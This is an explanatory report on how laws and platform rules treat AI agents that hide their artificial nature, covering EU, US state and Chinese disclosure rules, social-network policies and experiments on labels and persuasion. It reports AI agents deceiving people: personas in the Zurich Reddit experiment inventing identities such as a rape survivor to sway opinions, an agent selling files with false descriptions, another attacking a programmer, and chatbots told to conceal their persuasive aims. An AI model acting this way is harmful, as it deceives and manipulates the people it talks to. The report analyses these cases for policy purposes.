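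Daniel's replies come under the provider's duty, so it matters who the provider is. The project that wrote the agent software is a stronger candidate than the company that rents out the model, which supplies only one component of Daniel. The Act exempts much open-source software, but not from Article 50, although the European Commission excludes free, open-source components that are not AI systems in themselves. Because OpenClaw has no model of its own, its developers could call it a component. A regulator could answer that people install it to get a working agent, and that it comes with instructions, a schedule and the means to send messages. Its default character file opens with "You're not a chatbot", which would not help the developers show that they had designed the agent to identify itself.

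If the software is only a component, Nadia may be the provider herself, because she joined it to a model and put the result into service. The guidelines treat an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use as a provider, and the Act's definition includes individuals. As a provider, she could not rely on the exemption for personal use, which covers only the duties of deployers. She would have to make sure that Daniel told people he was an AI and that his longer posts carried a watermark. She could argue that filling in a few settings is not "developing" an AI system, or that she did not put Daniel into service under her own name. The guidelines do not settle either point.

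Article 50 does not require the social network to tell Daniel's readers that an AI wrote the posts, as long as the network only carries posts written by other people's AI. The Commission encourages, but does not require, platforms to preserve marks on AI content and help users detect it. A network's own rules may require more.

The law is much clearer when a company supplies the finished agent. PawLogic offers iLands agents under its own brand, so it would be their provider, and it would struggle to argue that emails to European academics were unforeseeable. It would have to make every agent identify itself, whatever the user wanted. A user who regularly sold an agent's work would count as a professional deployer and would have to label deepfakes and any articles on public matters that no person had reviewed.

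### California's bot law

California was early to pass a law on bots, SB 1001, which took effect on 1 July 2019. The law firm Steptoe says legislators were partly concerned about election interference, such as Twitter bots that post about fake news. The law places its duty on the person who uses the bot. It defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person".

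The law's main provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California while intending to mislead them about its artificial identity. It applies only if the user does this to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. The user is not liable if they clearly and conspicuously disclose that they are using a bot.

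These conditions exclude most of the personas in the main cases. MJ Rathbun's post attacked a programmer and did not concern a sale or an election. "Michael Chen", who emailed Nathan Calvin for Acutus, wanted quotations. The AI that identified itself as Christopher was selling something but had disclosed that it was an AI. Daniel Roux comes closer to meeting the conditions if he tells Californians how to vote, but a prosecutor would still need to show that Nadia meant to deceive them about the content of his posts as well as about his being an AI.

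Odile Finch, an agent that sells game files with a false description, shows why intent is difficult to determine. If the student behind Odile chose a human name so that buyers would trust the listing, he may have broken the law. If he only told the agent to make and sell games, and it chose both the name and the false claims, he may not have intended to mislead anyone. AB 316 bars him from blaming the AI, but it doesn't make up for a lack of intent. SB 1001 therefore favours an inattentive operator, much as the actual malice rule does in defamation.

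SB 1001 also exempts service providers of online platforms, as Epiq's *Not Even Bots Are Safe From California Law Makers* notes, so a network need not look for undisclosed bots. The law sets no penalty of its own, but public prosecutors can use California's general unfair competition law, which allows up to $2,500 for each violation.

A bill to strengthen the law has stalled. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) says generative AI has increased the number of bots since 2018. According to AGORA's *California AB 410*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, the bill would have required clear disclosure and let officials seek $1,000 for each violation. A committee held it back in August 2025, and it was still not law in April 2026.

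California has moved faster on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. A law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 requires their operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it human. It also requires regular reminders to minors, as Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes bill restricting youth access to AI chatbots* reports. The law applies to whoever offers the companion service and excludes bots that only do customer service. New York has had a similar law in force since November 2025. Neither law is likely to cover an agent that writes articles or sells songs, unless it also offers companionship.

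### Utah, Maine and New York

Maine's 2025 law is simpler than California's. It requires a business to give clear notice when it uses a chatbot with consumers in a way that could mislead a reasonable person into thinking the chatbot is human. Tech Policy Press describes the test as whether reasonable consumers "might otherwise be deceived". The test concerns the consumer's likely belief, so nobody has to prove what the operator intended. The student who ignored Odile would therefore be in a weaker position with a buyer in Maine than with one in California. The law covers only trade with consumers, so it would not help someone an agent had insulted or asked for an interview.

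Utah's 2024 law, as amended in 2025, requires a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer to disclose this if the consumer clearly asks. This does not help a customer who is convinced that Odile is human, because they have no reason to ask. People in licensed occupations, such as medicine, must disclose their use of generative AI at the start of certain high-risk conversations. The state can impose fines of up to $2,500 for each violation. Utah also does not allow a business to defend itself against a consumer protection claim by saying that the AI made the offending statement.

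Since 9 June 2026, New York law has required anyone who produces or creates an advertisement to disclose conspicuously that it contains a synthetic performer, if they actually know that it does. A synthetic performer is a computer-made figure that looks like a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. The penalty is $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Audio advertisements are exempt, as are most advertisements for films and games that also use synthetic performers. Television channels and websites that only carry an advertisement are not liable.

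This law would cover a skincare company that invents a woman and makes a video of her using its cream. It is less certain to cover an AI influencer that praises the cream in an ordinary post, because somebody would have to show that the post is an advertisement.

### AI influencers and fake reviews

Federal advertising rules can apply to an AI influencer, though they were not written mainly for AI. The FTC's EndorsementGuides explain how the agency applies the general ban on deceptive advertising. Since 2023, they have defined an endorser as someone who is or appears to be a person, so an invented influencer can be an endorser. If a company pays for the praise or owns the influencer, the post must clearly disclose the connection. The Guides do not generally require the post to say that the influencer is an AI.

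An AI influencer also cannot have tried a skin cream, so its claim that "this cleared up my skin in a week" is false even if the post clearly discloses its sponsor. A separate FTC rule, in force since October 2024, prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews and testimonials that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. Each knowing violation carries the same maximum civil penalty as an unlawful commercial email.

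If a rival café had arranged Tessa Marlow's report of eleven poisoned guests, the FTC could use its ban on deceptive practices against the rival. Its review rule might also apply if the network counted as a place for consumer reviews. The label "I am an AI" would not excuse the rival, because the report would still be false. A hobbyist who ran Tessa for fun would be harder for the FTC to act against, since the review rule is aimed at businesses.

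The FTC has become more reluctant to pursue companies that only make the tools. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose writing software could turn a few words into a detailed customer review, and barred the company from selling a review-writing service. The agency set that order aside in December 2025, saying its complaint had not met the legal requirements and the order unduly burdened AI innovation. It kept the rule against businesses that publish fake reviews. Most of these laws similarly place responsibility on the operator rather than the toolmaker, which offers little protection against a fake reviewer whose operator nobody can find.

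Federal action has made the future of state laws somewhat uncertain. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so operators who ignored Maine's or New York's rules because of it would be taking a considerable risk.

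### China's two kinds of label

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, with a national technical standard that specifies the labels. The measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and require two kinds of label. People can see or hear an explicit label, such as a line of text or a spoken notice. An implicit label is data inside the file that software can read.

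Unlike Article 50, the measures give much of the work to social networks and other platforms. A platform must check uploaded files for an implicit label and, if it finds one, tell users that the content is AI-generated. If the file has no such label but the uploader declares that AI made it, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration, but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected. This warns readers about some of the AI content that uploaders don't declare, but it will also flag some human work, because no detector is fully reliable.

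The uploader must also declare AI content, even if they post as a hobby. If Nadia and her network were in China, she would have to declare Daniel's posts, and the network would have to look for any she missed. An AI company may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and the company has explained the user's own duty to label. The company must then record who received the copy and keep that record for at least six months.

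In December 2025 the Chinese internet regulator published draft rules for services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally. The draft required these services to tell users that they were talking to an AI and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Like the American companion laws, it mainly concerned emotional dependence, so it would hardly affect an agent that sends the same stranger one sales email a month.

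### Which laws ask for a name

Almost all of these duties can be met without saying who operates the AI. A statement that the account is a bot satisfies California's bot law, and a notice that the consumer is not dealing with a human satisfies Maine's. Some laws require a name, but often not the one an injured party needs. California's AI Transparency Act, whose start date the legislature moved to 2 August 2026, requires large generative AI services to put their own name in the hidden data of the images, audio and video they create. China's implicit label likewise contains the name or code of the service provider. Neither requires the name of the customer who chose what to make. The FTC's endorsement rules are more useful because they can reveal the company that paid for a post, but only if there was a payment or another connection to disclose.

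The EU deliberately keeps the creator's identity out of its machine-readable marks. The European Commission says that the marks focus on how content came about, "not on who created the content", and that information about the creator should not be processed for this purpose. Privacy is a good reason for this, since a student who uses AI to illustrate a political leaflet should not have to leave a traceable signature in every copy.

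The same guidelines are much stricter about agents, which must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting" so that people know who delegated authority and who is accountable. If providers followed this, Christopher's emails would name his user as well as identify him as an AI, and Kgomo would have known whom to ask about the offer. But Article 50(1) itself requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI, so a provider could argue that the Commission has added a duty the legislators did not write. A provider that adds a field for the operator's name also may not know whether the operator has filled it in truthfully. The guidelines suggest that digital identity wallets could help verify agents, but they do not require anyone to use one.

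To be exempt from labelling AI-generated public-interest text, a publisher must have someone with editorial responsibility and, under the guidelines, should make that person's or organisation's identity and contact details easy to find. A publisher that labels the text as AI-generated need not name an editor under Article 50. A site could therefore publish Aria Bloom's unreviewed articles with a clear AI label and no editor to contact. This would meet its labelling duty but give readers less accountability than a site that reviewed the articles and omitted the label.

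Older laws not written for AI often do more to identify an agent's operator than AI disclosure laws do. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires commercial online services to publish their provider's name, address and email. In the United States, CAN-SPAM requires a postal address in commercial email. These rules can apply to a business that sells through an agent, but they generally don't cover a hobbyist like Nadia or the operator of MJ Rathbun.

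Legislators could extend the duty to hobbyists, but in the United States they would run into the constitutional protection of anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman who had handed out her own campaign leaflets and struck down a state law that required names on them. An operator could argue that an agent's posts deserve the same protection, at least if a person decided what the agent should say. Requiring a working contact instead of a published name would interfere less with anonymity. The EU's guidelines already let a publisher give contact details for a function, such as the editor's desk, instead of a named employee. A similar address on Tessa Marlow's profile would give the café owner somewhere to send her complaint, though she would still need a real name if nobody replied and she had to sue.

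## What disclosure changes in readers and buyers

Lawmakers require disclosure partly because they hope people will behave differently once they know they are dealing with an AI. In experiments, disclosure has reduced sales, sometimes sharply, and made people trust a text less, but it has done very little to stop an AI from changing their opinions.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post opinions there and invite others to argue against them. Posters award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider, so the deltas are a record of who persuaded whom.

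Many of the accounts used invented identities. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, another "as a Black man" who criticised Black Lives Matter, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 archived comments from 33 accounts and found that 43% claimed an identity or experience in the first person. That figure is approximate because a language model classified the comments and the researchers checked only a sample of its identity labels.

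*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes a system that assigned each post at random to one of three methods. In the generic version, the models were given only the post. In the personalised version, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third version used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The system drafted 16 replies each time, a model chose one by knockout tournament, and an account posted it, typically about 15 minutes later. The team said that a researcher had reviewed every comment for harmful content.

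Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. The difference between personalised and generic comments is well within the margin of error, so the profiling may have added nothing.

These rates probably overstate how persuasive the AI was. The team commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478. The Decoder reports a total of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or just under 8%. That is still more than twice the human rate, but the human figure includes every direct reply, however hasty, while each AI comment was chosen over 15 other drafts. The experiment is good evidence that a hidden AI can persuade people, but it had no labelled accounts for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the hiding helped.

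### Who answered for it

The researchers told the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. The team apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst breaches of research ethics she had seen, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports.

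The team says in its summary that the university's ethics committee approved the study. According to the university's account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The university said that this advice was not binding and that the researchers were responsible for their own project. The article also prints the team's prompt for the profiling model, in which the team falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent.

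The principal investigator received a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers agreed not to publish their results. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they permanently gave up using the data. But the university would not name the researchers or their department.

An institution answered for the Zurich team's comments, which is more than Scott Shambaugh got from MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator. The team also had less room to blame its software, because it said a person had read each comment before it was posted. Someone who had confided in the account that posed as a rape survivor could complain to the university, but could not learn who had approved that comment.

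### Labels and opinions

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison that the Zurich study lacked, though in a survey. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI had written it, some saw one saying that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase with the AI label differed from the increase with no label by about a tenth of a point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

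The result was much the same for conversations. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a persuasive AI about one of 60 policy issues in July 2026, days before the EU's disclosure duty took effect. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. The shift fell to 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

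The label may have failed because at least 98% of participants knew, even without it, that they had talked to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore say that their result does not settle whether labels help in a social media feed, where a reader may have no idea who or what wrote a post.

A label might even make an AI more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed low-stakes questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 study that found similar persuasion either way, so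 the effect may depend on the topic.

These findings seem to conflict with a large body of work in which people rate AI less favorably. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI instead of a human. But a reader can think less of a text because a machine wrote it and still come away agreeing with it, so studies that measure opinion before and after reading are a better guide to persuasion than ratings are.

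*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden persuasion over eight weeks by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by the equivalent of 21 points.

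Everyone knew they were using a chatbot, so this compares covert with open persuasion rather than labelled with unlabelled text. The covert chatbot could also argue only once the subject came up, so its users may have read far fewer arguments. The result is reassuring about assistants that slip politics into other conversations, but less so about a forum like r/ChangeMyView, where people ask for the argument.

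### What a label costs a seller

Labels have had clearer effects on sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, a 2019 study, Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers thought the disclosed bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though it performed the same. The drop in purchases was smaller when the disclosure came late or the customer had used AI before.

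That last finding is a reason to think the 80% figure is out of date, since few people in 2019 had talked to a capable chatbot and many now have. A more recent field experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) tested a voice chatbot on 11,000 truck drivers who used a Chinese freight platform. Disclosure reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11%. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a driver who answers a call about a load may earn money from it, while a customer on a sales call is being asked to spend money.

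Telling shoppers about a chatbot's motives has not protected them much either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants who shopped with a chatbot that promoted certain products chose one of them about 61% of the time. With a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand, the figure was 55.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants may have resisted more because they read the chatbot's instructions word for word, including the order to hide its goal, whereas the shoppers saw a general notice of the kind familiar from search pages.

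### When hiding the AI pays

A seller who thinks only about money will hide the AI if the extra profit exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose the student behind Odile Finch, the agent that sells game files, deliberately passes it off as human. It talks to 1,000 Californians, and 5% of them buy a $20 file. The student makes $1,000, nearly all of it profit. Under California's bot law, the penalty can reach $2,500 per violation, and a court might count the whole campaign as one violation or each conversation separately.

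The table shows how high the chance of being caught must be before hiding stops being profitable. The number of customers, the price and the 5% are invented for illustration. Only the two percentages in the first column come from experiments, and using the second percentage here assumes that purchases would fall as much as the truck drivers' responses did.

| Sales lost by disclosing | Extra profit from hiding | Break-even chance with one $2,500 penalty | Break-even chance with 1,000 penalties |
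|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (Luo and colleagues) | $800 | 32% | about 1 in 3,100 |
| 11% (Xu and colleagues) | $110 | 4.4% | about 1 in 23,000 |

If the older sales result still held and the student faced a single penalty, officials would have to catch almost a third of such sellers to make hiding unprofitable. A separate penalty for each conversation could bring the total to $2.5 million, but a court would be unlikely to fine a student that much for selling $1,000 of game files. The calculation also leaves out refunds and the loss of the account, both of which give sellers more reason to be honest.

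A large fine does little to deter the student if nobody can find them. With a throwaway email address and payment in cryptocurrency, the student's chance of being caught may be so close to zero that they gain by hiding even at the highest penalty. Raising that chance from one in 10,000 to one in 100 would deter the student as much as making the fine 100 times larger.

### A right to know, or someone to complain to

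Labels can also be defended without these numbers, because people may be entitled to know what they are talking to even if it doesn't change what they do, much as a patient is entitled to know that a medical student is doing the examination. The forum's users could award a delta for an argument and still resent having had it with a machine. A commenter on Retraction Watch disagreed, saying that users were persuaded by the words and that everyone on the forum used a pseudonym anyway.

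That objection works for an argument about teachers' pay, which is as good or bad whoever makes it. It fails for the man who said he had been abused at 15, because his comment's credibility depended on his having lived through it. With an AI label, readers would have known that nobody had. We can learn little about such cases from the persuasion experiments. Gallegos and colleagues used messages based on evidence and expert opinion, and they expect that a label would reduce an AI's persuasiveness more if it tried to sound human.

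The more sceptical view is that a label without a named operator does little. Such a label did not reduce persuasion in the best recent tests, and it gives a cheated buyer nobody to ask for a refund. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a large effect only when they revealed what the campaign had told its chatbot to do, and people who saw this also favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. But an operator has to supply that information and may lie about it, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. None of the experiments described here tested whether naming the operator would change anything.

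Readers and buyers are entitled to know when they are dealing with an AI agent. That is reason enough to require a label, which an honest operator can add in one line of text, even though the label probably won't prevent manipulation.

### Trust in whatever has no label

Labels can also mislead readers about unlabelled content. If most AI accounts carry a label, readers may mistake an unlabelled AI account for a person, which gives an operator who ignores the rules a more trusting audience. Research on disputed content has found a similar effect. When only some items carry a warning, the others gain credibility, even after researchers explain how the labelling works, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites several studies in which AI labels increased belief in misleading AI content that had no label.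 It also cites evidence that labelled posts can get less engagement, which gives operators another reason to leave the label off.

These studies concern individual pieces of content, and none measured whether labels elsewhere on a network make people trust an unlabelled account more over weeks or months. The effect could be stronger for accounts, because a persona such as Daniel Roux has a portrait, a history and friendly replies that make him seem human. It could also fade as people learn that many AI accounts have no label. A network could test this by introducing account labels in some regions before others and comparing how users there treat the unlabelled accounts.

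## The rules of social networks and marketplaces

The EU's AI Act probably doesn't require Nadia, the hobbyist in Lyon, to label the posts of her agent Daniel Roux. The social network can require it anyway, because she accepted its terms when she opened the account. A platform's rules cover hobbyists as well as companies, and a platform can suspend an account in minutes without going to court. But suspension is about the most it can do, and it can't order Nadia to pay anyone. It also decides for itself how hard to look for people who break its rules.

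### What X requires of a bot

X has some of the most detailed rules of any large network. Its *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, make users "ultimately responsible" for everything their accounts do, including through connected software. Users need X's written approval before they have an AI reply to people automatically. A bot may reply or send private messages only to people who have shown that they want to hear from it, for example by mentioning it. Following the bot does not count. The bot may send only one reply per interaction, must offer an easy way to opt out, and may not like posts.

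X also tells developers that a bot must carry an "Automated" label, name its operator in its profile and link to an account that a person manages. The bot may not pose as a human. The operator must use X's official programming interface, so an agent that clicks through the website in a browser, as an OpenClaw agent can, risks permanent suspension.

On X, Daniel Roux would need a label, a link to Nadia's account and permission to answer anyone. Most disclosure laws require only the label. The link may not reveal who runs the account, because X lets people use invented names. If Tessa Marlow posted her report of eleven poisoned guests on X, the café's owner could follow the link to Tessa's operator and find an account called "soupfan88". She could send her complaint there too, but she still wouldn't know the operator's name.

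Operators also used to choose whether to display the label. X's *About automated account labels* describes a setting that, once the operator switches it on, shows the label and the managing account. X now offers developers a type of bot account that has no password and is controlled by software through a secret token. It always shows the words "Automated by" and the owner's handle. An operator who wants to hide can still open an ordinary account.

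### How other sites compare

The table compares the rules that matter most for an agent with its own account. The entry for X reflects its 2026 rules. Most of the other entries are long-standing rules that the sites wrote for simpler bots.

| Site | Can an agent have its own account? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | Label, named operator, linked human-managed account, approval for AI replies |
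| Facebook | Not a personal profile | Profiles are for people under their everyday names; a persona can have a Page, which a person must manage |
| Reddit | Yes | Moderators of each forum can ban bots or AI comments |
| Bluesky | Yes | A bot should interact only with people who tag it |
| mastodon.social | Not if it runs on generative AI | A bot label makes no difference; other Mastodon servers set their own rules |
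| LinkedIn | No | Members must be real people and may not use unauthorised bots to post, comment or send messages |
| GitHub | Yes | A person must open the account, accept the terms and answer for what it does |
| English Wikipedia | Yes, with approval | Separate bot account; volunteers approve its tasks in advance; the operator answers for its edits |

GitHub's rule gives the company someone to hold responsible, but it didn't help Scott Shambaugh, because the public can't see who opened an account. Wikipedia's rule provides the most scrutiny. It suits a bot that repairs dead links, since volunteers can judge that task. They could hardly approve the tasks of an agent like MJ Rathbun, which chose its own work from day to day.

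An operator who loses an account can often appeal. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosts must give reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account. All but small platforms must also accept complaints about these decisions for at least six months, and must not let software alone decide them. The right to complain belongs to the user, which here means the operator, so MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to appeal on the agent's behalf and might have had to give up some anonymity.

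Mastodon, free software for running a social network, has no single policy. Thousands of independent servers run it or compatible software and exchange posts in a network called the fediverse. *What Happened When mastodon.social Suspended My AI Agent Account*, by Andy, an AI agent that runs on Claude, reports that the largest server suspended Andy because the server "does not host generative AI accounts". Andy had its bot label switched on, and one of the posts the moderators cited was its explanation that it kept memory files and took direction from an operator.

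The figures in Andy's post offer little support for its conclusion that agents can find more tolerant servers. Only one of the eight servers it lists let the agent post without trouble. Three others required a human-verification test that the agent couldn't pass, and the agent couldn't log in to another three.

A complete ban is reasonable for a community that wants to talk to people, and it is simpler to apply than a rule that separates good bots from bad ones. But an agent that had not mentioned its memory files might still have its account, so the ban gives operators a reason not to label their agents as AI.

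### Moltbook's claim posts and puzzle

Moltbook, by contrast, admits agents and tries to keep people from posting. The American entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. An agent registers through the site's programming interface, and its owner then "claims" it by posting a message on X. The claim shows that someone who controls an X account says the agent is theirs, but it doesn't give that person's real name or show that software writes the agent's posts.

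Most registered agents don't have even that. On 6 June, the site counted 2,895,874 agents, but humans had verified only 206,839 of them (about 7%). For a few days in January, a claim showed little about who controlled an agent, because an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Schlicht, who said he had not written any of the site's code himself, took the site offline to fix the fault and replaced every agent's access key.

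People were also getting onto Moltbook. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) noted in early February that some seemed to be role-playing as AI. Later that month the site added its puzzle, a maths problem about lobsters, written in scrambled text and with a short time limit. A language model can read the text much faster than a person can. But people can hand the puzzle to a model, so solving it shows only that the poster has access to one, as anyone with a phone did by 2026.

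Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed price. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) calls the site a "chatroom for chatbots". Moltbook had new terms of service within days of the purchase.

### What "solely responsible" does

The January terms made the agents responsible for what they posted, according to the South Korean news site DigitalToday. Taken literally, this would have left an injured person with nobody to claim from. Under the March terms, AI agents have no legal rights, and users are "solely responsible" for what their agents do or fail to do, "whether they act autonomously or otherwise", as quoted in AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*. Users are responsible even for results they did not intend.

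The new clause mainly protects Meta against its own users. If a user's agent harasses people, Meta can suspend the user without having to show that the user told the agent to do it. A user whose agent loses their money to another agent's scam will find it hard to claim the loss from Meta. If somebody sues Meta over the agent's posts, Meta can cite the clause when it asks the user to cover the cost, though an express promise by the user to pay would give Meta a stronger claim.

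An injured outsider never agreed to the platform's terms, so isn't bound by them. Suppose a restaurant's contract makes its fishmonger solely responsible for bad oysters. A diner who falls ill can still sue the restaurant, which then has to recover the money from the fishmonger. Likewise, if Tessa Marlow posted on Moltbook, the clause could not stop the café's owner from suing Meta. In the United States, Section 230 probably would stop the owner, but Congress created that protection and it would apply whatever the terms said.

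The clause doesn't prove her case against Tessa's operator either, but it might help her as evidence. An operator who has accepted responsibility for an agent's unintended acts can't easily claim that such acts were unimaginable.

Moltbook would have the most trouble enforcing the clause against its youngest users. The minimum age is 13, and *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* mentions new language on parental consent. American courts generally let minors back out of contracts, so a 14-year-old's promise to take responsibility for an agent may be hard to enforce unless a parent has made it too.

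### Meta's characters and Bilibili's fish

Meta had earlier run personas of its own, giving 28 AI characters profiles on Facebook and Instagram in 2023 that people could follow and exchange messages with (Lucia, 2026, *AI agent accounts on Bilibili and beyond*). Meta said that people had run the profiles as an experiment. The company removed the profiles in January 2025, when users were raising doubts about the characters and complaining that they could not block them.

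One of the characters, Liv, had a profile describing a Black queer mother of two. Liv told the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah that its creators included no Black people. A chatbot's account of its own makers is poor evidence, but the company responsible was clear. Meta was the developer, the operator and the platform, so everyone knew where to complain and Meta could delete the profiles itself. But no separate platform could overrule Meta while users waited for a way to block the profiles.

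Agents have more recently become popular on Bilibili, a Chinese video site. Accounts with names such as "Big Fat Fish" and "Little Flying Whale" post videos, reply to one another in the comments and like each other's posts. The first video from another account, "DeepSeek Whale Girl in Operation", drew more than three million views. In November 2026 Lucia reported that Bilibili had started asking users how it should handle these accounts.

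Without waiting for the result, some viewers installed "Big Fat Fish Removal Plan", a free browser extension that looks for suspected AI accounts and marks, collapses or hides their comments. It gives them control that Meta's users lacked and that China's labelling rules don't provide, since a label on a video is of limited use to someone who wants to avoid the whole account. The extension changes only what its own user sees, so mistaking a person for an AI does less damage than wrongly banning them. But that person may never learn that some viewers can't see their comments, and has nobody to appeal to.

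### Finding accounts that don't declare themselves

Labels such as X's depend largely on operators who are willing to use them. The Zurich researchers wanted Reddit's users to believe they were arguing with people, so no voluntary label would have exposed their accounts. To find such accounts, a network has to search for them itself.

X began testing suspected bots with a "liveness check" in the autumn of 2026. If its systems detect activity that looks automated, the user must submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, according to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026). X also plans to accept a hand wave at the camera. Elon Musk promised to defeat the site's bots when he bought it in 2022, but Hutchinson cites reports that the problem has worsened since.

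The check shows that a person was present at that moment. Nadia could wave at the camera and let Daniel go back to posting a few seconds later. Doing this for thousands of accounts would take much more work, so the check should work better against spam networks than against a hobbyist with one agent. The check also doesn't reveal the person's identity to other users.

X is also testing labels on individual posts. Its head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, showed examples in New York on 10 November 2026. Software applies the labels, which explain why it flagged a post, and the author can dispute them. X hopes to use the disputes to improve its detector. In *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that O'Herlihy favors automation for its speed. Hutchinson worries that wrongly flagged creators will be annoyed.

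A detector may wrongly flag many people even if it is quite good. Imagine that undeclared agents run 50,000 of a network's million accounts. A detector that catches 90% of the agents finds 45,000. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 950,000 people, that adds 19,000, so about 30% of the accounts it flags belong to humans. If there were only 10,000 agents, the same detector would flag 9,000 agents and 19,800 people, and more than two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. These error rates are invented, but any detector with fixed error rates has the same problem when agents are rare.

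A network with such a detector should therefore respond in a way that an innocent user can easily put right, such as asking for a hand wave or adding a label with a right of reply, rather than with an automatic ban. X's post labels also indicate something different from its account labels. A person who has a chatbot tidy up her post may get an accurate AI label, even though she read every word and is fully accountable for it.

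Smaller networks have fewer options. According to fediversereport, an account that covers these networks, AI-generated membership applications are overwhelming the fediverse servers that screen new members, and moderators can't tell them from human ones. One person replied that servers could ask for handwritten letters. Another predicted that people who had resisted identity checks to verify age would end up campaigning for identity checks to prove they were human.

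### Identity checks for sellers

Marketplaces have to know more about some of their users than social networks do. In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act has required marketplaces to verify "high-volume" sellers since June 2023. These are sellers who, in any 12-month period of the previous two years, made at least 200 sales of new or unused consumer products on the marketplace and earned at least $5,000 in revenue from those sales.

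The marketplace then has ten days to collect the seller's name, bank details, tax number, email address and phone number, and another ten to verify them. A company must also supply an official document or the identification of someone who acts for it. If the seller doesn't cooperate, the marketplace must suspend the seller's sales. Sellers with annual revenue of $20,000 or more must also show buyers their name, address and contact details, though someone who works from home can usually keep the street address private.

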